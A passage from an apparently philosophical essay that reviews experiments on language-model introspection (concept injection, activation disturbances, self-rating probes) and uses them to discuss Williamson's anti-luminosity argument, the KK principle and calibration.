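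At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one. That is a good record, but a model that raised false alarms 3 per cent of the time would still make no mistakes in 100 such trials about one time in twenty.

Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey added two or four times the concept's vector. At lower strengths, it usually reported nothing unusual. At higher strengths, the concept dominated its response. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. At the highest strengths, it often produced garbled text. It succeeded most often when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, it sometimes noticed only after it had started talking about the concept. After an injection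 of "amphitheaters", it denied detecting anything, used the word by accident and then corrected itself. Such a report fails Lindsey's requirement that the state's influence be internal, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

A model with a very strong injection may be unable to report anything, so detection does not simply improve as the state gets stronger. In the cold morning example it does, and the woman is best placed to know that she feels cold at dawn, when she is freezing.

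Detection also depended on the concept injected and the wording of the question. Some concepts went undetected at strengths that were enough for others, and abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were detected most often. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

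### A general shift towards "yes"

If an injection made a model answer "yes" to any question, its "yes" would not be evidence that it had detected the injection. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often.

Hahami and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and got the opposite result. They injected vectors at eight layers and five strengths and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought at a given sentence. They then subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19 on average. If any rise counts as a detection, the model was right 97.3 per cent of the time.

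They then asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the same injection raised the difference by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection was a general shift towards "yes". A rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves the difference below zero, so the typical answer remained "NO". Three of the same researchers found the same bias in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of how to train small models to introspect, in all 40 combinations they tested.

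Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for a subtler version of this bias in Gemma3-27B, in which the model detects a concept only when the concept's vector points in a direction that promotes "yes". If a single direction were responsible, then for any two concepts A and B, the model might react to the vector A − B or to its opposite, B − A, but not to both. It reacted to both in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts.

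They also subtracted the average vector of the undetected concepts from that of the detected ones, and swapped the vectors' components along the resulting direction between the two groups. Giving detected concepts the components of undetected ones cut their detection rate from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Swapping everything except those components cut it to 44.4 per cent, so this direction carries much of the signal but not all of it. This answers the objection for Gemma3-27B but not for Llama 3.1 8B, where the shift accounts for everything, so researchers need to repeat the control for each model they test.

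### Locating an injection and comparing two strengths

A shift towards answering "yes" cannot help a model identify which sentence received an injection, so Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on that task. They showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at one of them and asked for that sentence's number. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for certain numbers could not raise the score. Accuracy was 88 per cent for injections at layer 2 with a strength of 5, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It was 76 per cent at layer 3 with the same strength, and fell to chance or below at layers 11 to 20.

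The model could thus identify where an injection had been made, even though it could not report whether it had received one. Yes/no questions can lead researchers to miss an ability as easily as to credit a model with one it lacks.

Hahami and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring a margin for error. They injected the same vector at two sentences, using a different strength for each, and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For injections at layer 3, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73 per cent for strengths of 2 and 6. Accuracy was lower for 3 and 5, which are closer together. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47 per cent.

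These figures allow a rough estimate of how noisy the comparison is. Suppose that the model compares two internal readings of strength, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. If the strengths differ by Δ, its accuracy is

A(Δ) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 83 per cent at a difference of 4 gives a σ of about 3. Accuracy would then fall to 68 per cent at a difference of 2, to 59 per cent at 1 and to 51 per cent at 0.1. On these assumptions the model's judgement fades smoothly as the strengths approach each other, and a small enough step would leave it almost guessing.

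This estimate is rough. Strengths of 2 and 6 also differ by 4, but the 73 per cent accuracy for that pair gives a σ of about 4.6, so accuracy does not depend on the difference alone. It does not simply rise with the ratio either, since accuracy was higher for 3 and 7, which have a smaller ratio. Perhaps the weaker injections were barely detectable.

Comparing two strengths is also different from judging whether one exceeds a cut-off, a distinction Srinivasan drew with French and German. A model might correctly rank two injections by strength and still be unable to say whether either has a strength above 5.

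### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can also fail to report a state because the information never reaches its answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found an example in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about the injection. The wording of the first turn stayed fixed, so the model could not learn about the injection from the text and had to rely on traces in the activations stored from that turn.

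With a plain prompt, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

The model's intermediate layers help explain this. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would have favoured at that point. An injection produced a strong "yes" signal from about layer 48 of 64, which peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The signal may weaken because training discourages models from claiming unusual abilities, but the study does not establish the cause.

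Control questions limited how much of this a general "yes" bias could explain. Injection shifted the model's answers to obvious factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. An injection may therefore affect any answer the model is unsure about. In a separate test, the model had to identify which of nine concepts had been injected, again after the vector was gone. Under the best prompt it identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

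The explanatory document raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B. The original model did well on a vague question without any explanation. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked it whether some concept seemed particularly salient, its hit rate and rate of correct denials averaged at least 68 per cent. A low score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model could report under another.

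In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers with a probe's on the same trials. They used OLMo 3 32B because its developers publish copies of the model from throughout its training. The model read nine sentences, one of which had an added vector four times as long as a typical activation, and had to identify that sentence. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the probe had reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. The information was therefore available early in training, before the model had learned to use it. The finished model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time when the vector was added at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

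Other studies find that models can carry information about their internal states without being able to report it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight models from seven families and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance, although the information needed to answer was present inside them. The controls included trials with no alteration and random disturbances of matched impact, so a model could not succeed just by reacting to a disturbance. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tests models using a direction it associates with pain. The state changed a model's behaviour and could still be read at the point where its answer formed. A model trained to name the state did so without error, but without that training, reports of pain exceeded those in matched controls by at most 2.2 percentage points.

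### The circuits behind a detection

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma3-27B arrives at its answer after an injection. They broke the activity of its layers into features, components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection, so the model answers "No" by default. They weaken as the injection grows in either direction along a concept's vector. Hundreds of thousands of other features, which they call evidence carriers, sit earlier in the network. Each responds more strongly as an injection grows in a direction specific to that feature. When an injection affects enough evidence carriers, together they suppress the gates and the model stops answering "No".

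Experiments on the features support this account. When Macar and colleagues returned the leading gates to their uninjected activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they set the gates to activity typical of an injection without injecting anything, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later parts of the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise finds that separate components affect whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names.

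The gates depend on training. The base version of Gemma3-27B, trained only to predict text, claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on good answers alone did not have this effect.

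This circuit resembles a smooth readout more than an exact comparator. The activity of the main gate and the evidence carriers changed gradually with injection strength. The circuit also responded very differently to different concepts. At the same layer and strength, the model detected "Trees" 97 per cent of the time and "Monuments" never. An injection's strength therefore does not by itself determine how much evidence it produces, and a margin for error measured for one concept may not hold for another.

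### Neurofeedback and numerical ratings

Researchers can also ask a model about activations that arise during its ordinary processing, rather than ones they add. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. They recorded a model's activations on short sentences about moral and immoral acts, projected them onto a chosen direction and labelled each sentence by whether its projection was high or low. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. They reported that models could often predict the labels correctly.

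Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the labels also reflect the content of the sentences. If a direction separates moral from immoral acts, a model can learn the labels by judging the acts. Singh and colleagues therefore scrambled the moral labels before fitting the direction, so that it had no connection to morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. When the labels were based on the direction along which activations vary most, classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models.

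The poor result on arbitrary directions matters more for luminosity than the shortcut on meaningful ones. Luminosity allows any route to knowledge, so a model that works out its state from the sentence it has just read may still know what state it is in. An arbitrary direction defines a condition of the model as exactly as any other, but the shortcut doesn't work for it, and these models barely learned from examples to tell high values from low ones.

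Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked models to predict how strongly they leaned towards a remembered fact or a false claim in the prompt. Altering the models' activations changed these predictions, which the researchers took as evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers could predict the same labels from names in the prompt, such as France and Rome, without seeing the rest of it. Altering the activations could therefore change a model's prediction by disturbing its representation of the names. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of whether models can control their activations, by keeping the visible text constant and not revealing how the activations are scored. Across four models and three datasets, some settings still showed significant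 control.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested numerical self-reports. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and, after each turn, asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with probes trained to measure the same four states. Over the ten turns, the average happiness rating rose while the probe's reading of happiness before the question fell. After adjusting for changes over the conversation, they found a positive link between happiness ratings and probe readings in all eight models, but no consistent link for the other three states. Even where the link was positive and significant, probe readings taken before the question explained on average only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for readings taken after it.

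Asking the question changed the state, shifting the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last response also shifted it by that much. The ratings did depend partly on the states, because steering a model along a probe's direction moved the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But a rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept, so a model's rating of its happiness might reflect its interest as much as its happiness.

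A question about a model's state might end that state, so the model's rating, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether it knew the earlier state. This does not by itself refute luminosity, since the state might have been knowable until the question ended it.

### Telling a margin from a bias or a missing route

Opus 4.1's 20 per cent hit rate does not show that it has a margin for error. It might have missed the other injections because it was biased against answering "yes", because the information did not reach its answer, or because the altered states were too similar to its normal ones for it to distinguish. Only the last explanation involves the kind of margin that Williamson's argument needs.

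Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, helps to identify a reluctance to say "yes". Suppose that a model's internal evidence of an injection varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, that an injection moves the curve up, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes some criterion. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of injections that the model reports, F is the share of false alarms, and z is the inverse of Φ. A more cautious model has a higher criterion, which lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged.

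Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma3-27B a direction that makes models refuse requests. At one strength of removal, hits rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Sensitivity was about 1.8 after the removal. It would have been the same before if the true false-alarm rate had been about one in 850, which is easy to mistake for zero. The whole improvement might therefore have come from a lower threshold for reporting a detection.

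The document in *Latent Introspection* seems to have let more of the signal reach the answer. If we treat the average probabilities of "yes" as rates, sensitivity was about 0.1 under the plain prompt and 2.2 with the document. Only lowering the criterion for answering "yes" would have raised false alarms almost as much as hits. Both calculations are approximate because they pool concepts that the models detect at very different rates.

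Neither comparison can reveal a margin, because that takes a series of closely spaced cases around a cut-off, and each compares only one strength of injection with no injection. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a series in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed the activations of eight models while the models read a sentence, either by adding random noise or by dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest. These disturbances have no meaning, so they cannot push a model towards words related to a concept.

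The researchers first disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which one. At high enough strengths, every model was right at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached 100. The researchers then chose 11 strengths for each model, from the highest at which it was still guessing to the highest at which it could still answer simple questions about the text. At each strength, they showed the model one sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. No model said "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time without a disturbance, or more than 16.2 per cent of the time at the weakest strength. At the strongest, most models said "yes" to at least 66 per cent of the sentences with dropout and at least 95.9 per cent of those with noise. In five of the eight models, the rate of "yes" answers followed roughly an S-shaped curve, like the readout in the activation series.

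A general bias towards answering "yes" does not explain the rise. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked a question whose correct answer was "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French, the disturbances never raised the rate of "yes" answers above 17.1 per cent.

The weaker disturbances in the series give the best evidence of a margin. Dropout that removed 18 per cent of the numbers in Qwen3-32B's activations did disturb them, yet the model could not tell which of two sentences had been disturbed. Caution about saying "yes" cannot explain this failure, because both answers name a sentence. Stronger dropout did affect the model's answers, so disturbances can influence what it reports. Most likely, the 18 per cent dropout was too slight for it to detect. The highest dropout rate at which a model was still guessing ranged from 1.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B to 36 per cent for Seed-OSS-36B,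 so the margin appears to vary greatly between models.

With roughly 1,000 trials, an accuracy of 52 per cent would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The models also had to answer immediately with a single token, so they may not have done all they could to settle the question. A model that could reason first might detect weaker disturbances.

Olmo3.1-32B had a response bias in the same experiment. It located disturbances very accurately but rarely said "yes" when asked whether there had been one. Fornasiere and colleagues compared versions of the model from different stages of training and found that DPO had made it more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, but no less sensitive to disturbances.

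The series still has its cut-off between "undisturbed" and "disturbed" at zero. A direct test of the margin-for-error premise would put the cut-off in the middle of the range, for example by teaching a model to say "yes" only when dropout exceeded 30 per cent and then testing it at 29 per cent. Given the smooth curves, such a model would probably often answer wrongly at 29 per cent, but the curves do not show how often.

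### Whether such reports are introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that these experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense. They say that to count as introspective, a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, and it must come from a representation *of* those states. Concept injection meets the first requirement by design. They doubt that it meets the second, because the model may only be detecting that something is odd.

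To test this, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both distinguished injections from normal trials, but they frequently described these "gaslight" trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and Qwen-3-32B mostly reported no intervention. The researchers conclude that detecting injections is not enough to show introspection, but they do not conclude that these models lack it.

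Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise a related objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. In their experiments, models could detect that something had happened but often named the wrong concept. In *Latent Introspection*, the model often chose the right concept out of nine, which seems to count against their objection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such choices show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that their model can report interventions.

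Rubin and colleagues add that locating an injection may require very little. Even in an untrained network with random weights, their probe found the injected sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when they shuffled the labels. The architecture itself carries the trace of the injection forward, so a model can locate it by reading one conspicuous signal. Reporting why it gave a certain answer would be much harder.

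Fornasiere and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the objection that models detect only that something is unusual. In a harder task, they asked models which of two disturbances, masking or noise, a sentence had received. Most models did poorly, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved as the disturbances grew stronger. When offered the words "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B identified noise 86.7 per cent of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. A model that detected only that something was unusual could not have told the two disturbances apart. Fornasiere and colleagues do not know how the models connect these disturbances with words learned from text.

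Whether a state is luminous does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold, and they deny that such a rule monitors anything. But the rule works like the exact comparator, and if a model relied on it, the resulting belief about the activation's size could be as safe as any belief.

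The gaslight trials also bear on luminosity. If Llama-3.1-70B would also have reported an injection after an odd prompt, and that case is similar enough to a real injection, then its true reports of injections could easily have been false. Its belief that someone injected a thought would then not be knowledge, even when the injection was strong and the answer correct. This argument would not count against the broader belief that its state is unusual, because an odd prompt may well put the model in an unusual state.

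## Whether a model that knows something can know that it knows it

A language model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Whether it is also in a position to know that it knows this is a question about luminosity, with knowledge itself as the condition. Philosophers call the general claim the KK principle, because logicians write "she knows that p" as Kp and "she knows that she knows that p" as KKp:

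*If a subject knows something, she is in a position to know that she knows it.*

The anti-luminosity argument threatens this principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* points out, the argument covers any condition that a subject can gradually gain or lose, and knowledge seems to be one. The constitutive connection that might protect feelings from the argument does not protect knowledge. Perhaps nobody who attends carefully can wrongly believe that she feels cold, but people often wrongly believe that they know something. Weatherson and Conee both accept this limit on their defence.

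KK is still hard to give up. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, describe someone who says that it is raining but that she takes no stance on whether she knows that it is. The remark sounds incoherent, yet if KK fails, a rational person could be justified in making it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended KK for a demanding concept of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if no further inquiry could give her reason to stop believing it. Discovering that she did not know it would be such a reason, so her evidence must already rule out that discovery. Hintikka did not claim that the everyday concept of knowledge is this demanding.

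### Mr Magoo and the tree

Williamson has a separate argument against KK, in which nothing changes over time. It is the one about Mr Magoo, who judges by eye the height of a distant tree that is 666 inches tall, or about 17 metres. He can tell that it is not 60 inches tall and not 6,000, but he cannot tell its height to the inch. De Rizzo sets out the argument with four premises:

- Margin: for every whole number i, Magoo knows that a tree of i + 1 inches would leave him unable to know that its height is not i inches.
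- Start: Magoo knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
- KK: if Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.
- Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.

KK and closure apply only to propositions that matter to the reasoning, so Magoo does not need infinitely many levels of knowledge about his knowledge. We can state the KK premise with "knows" because Magoo is reflecting on the question.

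He begins by knowing that the tree is not 1 inch tall, and by KK he knows that he knows this. He also knows from his margin that if the tree were 2 inches tall, he would not know that it is not 1 inch tall. Together these imply that the tree is not 2 inches tall, so by closure he knows that too.

Now he repeats the reasoning. By KK, he knows that he knows that the tree is not 2 inches tall. If it were 3 inches tall, he would not know this, so it is not 3 inches tall, and by closure he knows that too. After 665 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

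At least one premise must therefore be false. Williamson rejects KK and defends closure, but a critic could reject closure instead, arguing that small risks of error add up across many premises.

In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson uses a simpler example to show how KK can fail. Someone looks from a distance at a clock face with one hand and no markings. Suppose she can rule out every position more than 10 degrees from the hand's actual position, and no others. When the hand points to 0 degrees, she knows that it is within 10 degrees of 0. But for all she knows, it points to 8 degrees. If it did, she could not rule out 16 degrees, so she would not know that it was within 10 degrees of 0. She therefore does not know that she knows it. Williamson proves that KK also fails in more complicated versions of the example under certain conditions, such as that the formal model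 treats all positions of the hand alike.

### The same reasoning about belief

De Rizzo's version for belief replaces "knows" with "believes". Magoo now believes that he is cautious, meaning that he never believes a height is wrong when it is only one inch below the true height. Whenever he believes something, he believes that he believes it, and he also believes whatever follows from his beliefs. After the same 665 rounds, he falsely believes that the tree is not 666 inches tall. Beliefs can be false, so this is not a contradiction and does not yet give us a reason to deny that belief is bright.

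This way out makes Magoo's belief about his own caution false. By the last round he also believes that the tree is not 665 inches tall, which a cautious person looking at a 666-inch tree would not believe. This contradicts De Rizzo's description of Magoo as actually being cautious. The same response doesn't work against the original argument, because whatever Magoo *knows* about his margin is true.

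Magoo can continue this reasoning past 666. If he reaches 6,000, he will have rejected every height in the range while still believing that the tree's height is somewhere in it. De Rizzo compares him to someone who believes that one ticket in a lottery will win but does not believe this of any particular ticket. Unlike that person, Magoo has inconsistent beliefs, because he rejects each height rather than merely not believing in it, and closure would make him believe an outright contradiction. Keeping belief bright and Magoo consistent probably requires giving up closure for belief.

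The luminosity of belief also survives the argument. If Magoo always knows what he believes, then he knows that he believes the tree is not 1 inch tall. But the margin premise concerns what he knows, and he can know that he believes something without knowing that he knows it, so the argument stops at its first step. De Rizzo grants that further assumptions about Magoo's knowledge would let it continue for small heights, but those assumptions become less plausible as the heights increase.

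### Keeping KK by giving up the margin

Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker defend KK by treating knowledge as a flow of information. Williamson, who counts Stalnaker's *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015) among the recent defences, illustrates the approach with a clock. Looking at the clock puts an observer in some internal state. If, in normal conditions, she is in that state only when the hand is in a certain region, the state carries the information that the hand is there, and she is in a position to know it.

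Suppose that in normal conditions only trees between 600 and 732 inches tall put Magoo in his present visual state. When conditions are normal, he knows that the tree is at least 600 inches tall. The connection between his state and the tree's height holds whenever conditions are normal, so his state also carries the information that he knows this. KK therefore holds here, but the margin premise fails. If the tree were exactly 600 inches tall, Magoo would know that it was not 599, because a 599-inch tree could put him in the same state only in abnormal conditions.

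Williamson objects that what is normal can change. Soon after it became normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. The defence relies on inferring "normally, it is normal that p" from "normally p", and such examples suggest that this inference is invalid.

He also objects that the approach credits an observer with exact knowledge of her own state, because a state trivially carries the information that one is in it, however finely we distinguish states. But a person's total state carries exact information about her blood pressure, and she still has to measure it. Even with an accurate image of the clock in her brain, she would still have to read the time from the image. The objection is especially strong for language models, since Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate a vector added to an early version of OLMo, while the model itself could only guess where it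 was.

### Learning that one knows by looking at the world

Das and Salow begin with how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take her address book. She goes through her friends one by one, recalls where each lives, and concludes that she knows all the addresses. She has answered a question about her own knowledge by thinking about her friends. Das and Salow describe this as following a rule, which they take from the philosopher Alex Byrne:

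*If p, believe that you know that p.*

They say that a person follows the rule if she applies it to something she knows, and merely tries to follow it if she applies it to something she only believes. Anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief, because she did know that p. In this respect the rule resembles a deduction such as inferring "p or q" from p. Both also require that a person have the relevant concepts and not lose her knowledge of the premise when she considers the conclusion.

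But the belief also has to be safe, and Das and Salow find a problem here. Suppose that whenever Magoo judges that a tree is at least some height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Faced with a 100-inch tree, he can know that it is at least 95 inches tall. He applies the rule and believes that he knows this. But he could easily have formed the same belief about a 98-inch tree. That tree would also be at least 95 inches tall, but he would not know it, because the most he could know is that it is at least 93 inches tall. So his belief that he knows the 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall seems unsafe, even though it is true.

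Das and Salow's answer depends on what the belief is based on. If Magoo bases it on *trying* to follow the rule, the false belief about the 98-inch tree has the same basis and makes the true one unsafe. If he bases it on *following* the rule, the false belief has a different basis, because he formed it from something he did not know. They favour an account on which the possible error does not count against the true belief, and argue that the natural alternatives have independent problems. They thus reject the original argument's margin premise as a principle about everything Magoo knows, while allowing that his eyesight has a margin for error.

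Williamson replies that having the same basis is transitive. If one belief has the same basis as a second, and the second has the same basis as a third, then the first has the same basis as the third. Moving the clock's hand by 1 degree should not change the basis of the observer's belief. By transitivity, moving it 180 degrees does not change the basis either, so her belief has the same basis as beliefs formed when the hand pointed the opposite way. If we instead compare beliefs with *similar* bases, this conclusion need not follow, but we lose the guarantee that Das and Salow rely on, because a case in which Magoo knows can be similar to one in which he does not.

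### A margin that can be used only once

Michael Cohen (2023) argues in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* that Magoo goes wrong when he repeats his reasoning. He imagines two teachers, Aya and Bob. Aya emails the students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob then writes that if they know from Aya's email that there is no quiz on a given day, there will be none the next day either. The students can work out that there is no quiz on Tuesday, but they cannot then rule out Wednesday, because their knowledge about Tuesday comes partly from Bob.

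Magoo's margin is similarly a fact about his eyesight. He knows by looking that the tree is not 1 inch tall, and he infers from the margin that it is not 2 inches tall. The margin covers only what he knows by looking, so it does not apply to this second fact. Dokic and Égré, and Sharon and Spectre, had earlier blocked repeating this inference by separating perceptual from reflective knowledge. Michael Cohen thinks his example makes this division unnecessary, since everything the students start from is testimony.

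Williamson might answer that all knowledge must be safe, so inferred knowledge has a margin as well. Michael Cohen replies that this does not show that all knowledge has the *same* margin. When someone judges a tree's height by eye, the similar cases may be trees of nearly the same height, but it is much less clear which cases are similar when a conclusion combines sight, testimony and inference.

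This reply is convincing against the 665 rounds of reasoning, but it does not solve the problem of the 98-inch tree. That problem depends on the margin of error in Magoo's eyesight and on whether his belief that he knows is safe, not on a chain of deductions. The dispute over KK therefore depends largely on whether the case in which he judges correctly without knowing is similar enough to his actual case to make that belief unsafe.

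### An odd thing to assert

In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst gives a reason to keep KK that doesn't depend on what is wrong with Magoo's reasoning. He argues that if KK fails, people can know and assert sentences of the form "If I don't know it, p". In the clock case, the observer knows that the hand is within 10 degrees of 0, but for all she knows, it points to 8 degrees and she doesn't know that it is within 10 degrees of 0. The hand is within 10 degrees of 0 in every possibility compatible with what she knows, including those where she lacks this knowledge. So she could apparently say, "If I don't know that the hand is within 10 degrees, it is." People don't say such things, and a defender of KK can easily explain why.

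The argument depends on what "if" means. *Indicative conditionals and epistemic luminosity* tests it against several theories of conditionals and concludes that, regardless of whether knowledge is luminous, whether people can know such sentences depends heavily on the theory. The oddity supports KK, but it doesn't show which of Magoo's other premises is false.

### Estimating a city's population

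A language model that recalls a city's population imprecisely is in much the same position as Magoo. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 inhabitants, and whenever the model judges that a city has at least a certain number of inhabitants, it could easily have made the same judgement about a city with up to 50,000 fewer. The similar cases might be other cities that produce nearly the same activations, or the same city if the model had been trained on slightly different texts.

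The model can know that the city has at least 950,000 inhabitants. To know that it knows this, it would have to know it in all the similar cases too. But about a city of 960,000 it can know only that there are at least 910,000. The strongest claim that it can know it knows is therefore that the city has at least 900,000 inhabitants. If the same margin m applies at every level, then for a city of N inhabitants, a claim that the model knows n times over can be no stronger than

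population ≥ N − nm.

With each extra layer of knowledge, the minimum population the model can know falls by 50,000, so after 20 layers it knows only that the population is not negative. The model can still know that it knows a modest claim, such as that the city has more than half a million people. The KK principle, which says that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it, fails for claims near the limit of what the model knows.

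Michael Cohen would deny that the margin has to stay the same at every level. His point matters in practice for models because the margin comes from the model's recall. If a user pastes in a census table that gives the population as 1,003,412, the model can copy the figure exactly, and the margin of 50,000 no longer applies. A margin measured on questions the model answers from memory therefore doesn't apply to questions about a document.

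A model could also use Das and Salow's rule. Asked whether it knows the population, it could recall a figure and then answer that it does. That answer would be right whenever the model knew the figure, but the model would also give it after recalling a wrong figure or hitting on the right one by luck. On Das and Salow's view, the model may still know that it knows when it does know the figure. However, a user cannot tell from the answer whether the model followed the rule or only tried to, so the claim to know adds nothing to the figure.

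### A right answer, a calibrated model and a known answer

Engineers more often ask whether a model's confidence is calibrated. Calibration here concerns confidence in answers to questions, and differs from the view that confidence about feeling cold should match how cold one feels. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence c, a share c is right:

P(right | confidence = c) = c.

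Calibration is a property of a set of answers, whereas each answer is right or wrong individually. Knowing that one knows also concerns a single answer, but it requires more than the answer being right.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare five philosophical definitions of knowledge and work out what each would mean for a language model. They treat a model as believing a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also mention a proposal for applying the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, in which a calibrated model's probability could serve as the justification that separates what it knows from what it merely believes.

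An example shows why calibration cannot do this alone. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger. Each reliably recalls the correct answer to 800 questions and guesses the other 200, getting half of those right. The models differ only in their confidence. They score 1 point for a right answer, lose 3 for a wrong one and get nothing for declining to answer, so a model should expect to gain from answering only if its confidence is above 0.75.

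| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 800 recalled answers | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Confidence in the 200 guesses | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at each level of confidence | 900 of 1,000 | 800 of 800; 100 of 200 |
| Score if it answers everything | 600 | 600 |
| Score if it answers only above 0.75 | 600 | 800 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A gives the same confidence to recalled answers, lucky guesses and unlucky guesses. If confidence is its only guide to whether it knows an answer, it cannot know of any particular answer that it knows it. If it concluded "I know this" every time, it would be wrong 200 times in 1,000 and could not tell which times. Its 800 recalled answers may still be knowledge. If so, those answers are right and its confidence in them is calibrated, but it does not know that it knows them.

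Model B can separate recall from guessing, but its perfect record at full confidence does not guarantee that it knows what it knows. Calibration depends only on the answers a model gave, while safety also depends on those it could easily have given. Suppose 40 of Model B's 800 confident answers would have been wrong if the user had asked which city was *smaller*. All 800 are still right and the model is perfectly calibrated, but those 40 answers are not safe. The model therefore does not know them, and its belief that it does is false.

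Fierro and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests of factual knowledge. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but give "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A test that used only the first wording would credit the model with knowledge. Trying several wordings is a better way to check whether a particular answer is safe than measuring the model's calibration on a thousand other answers.

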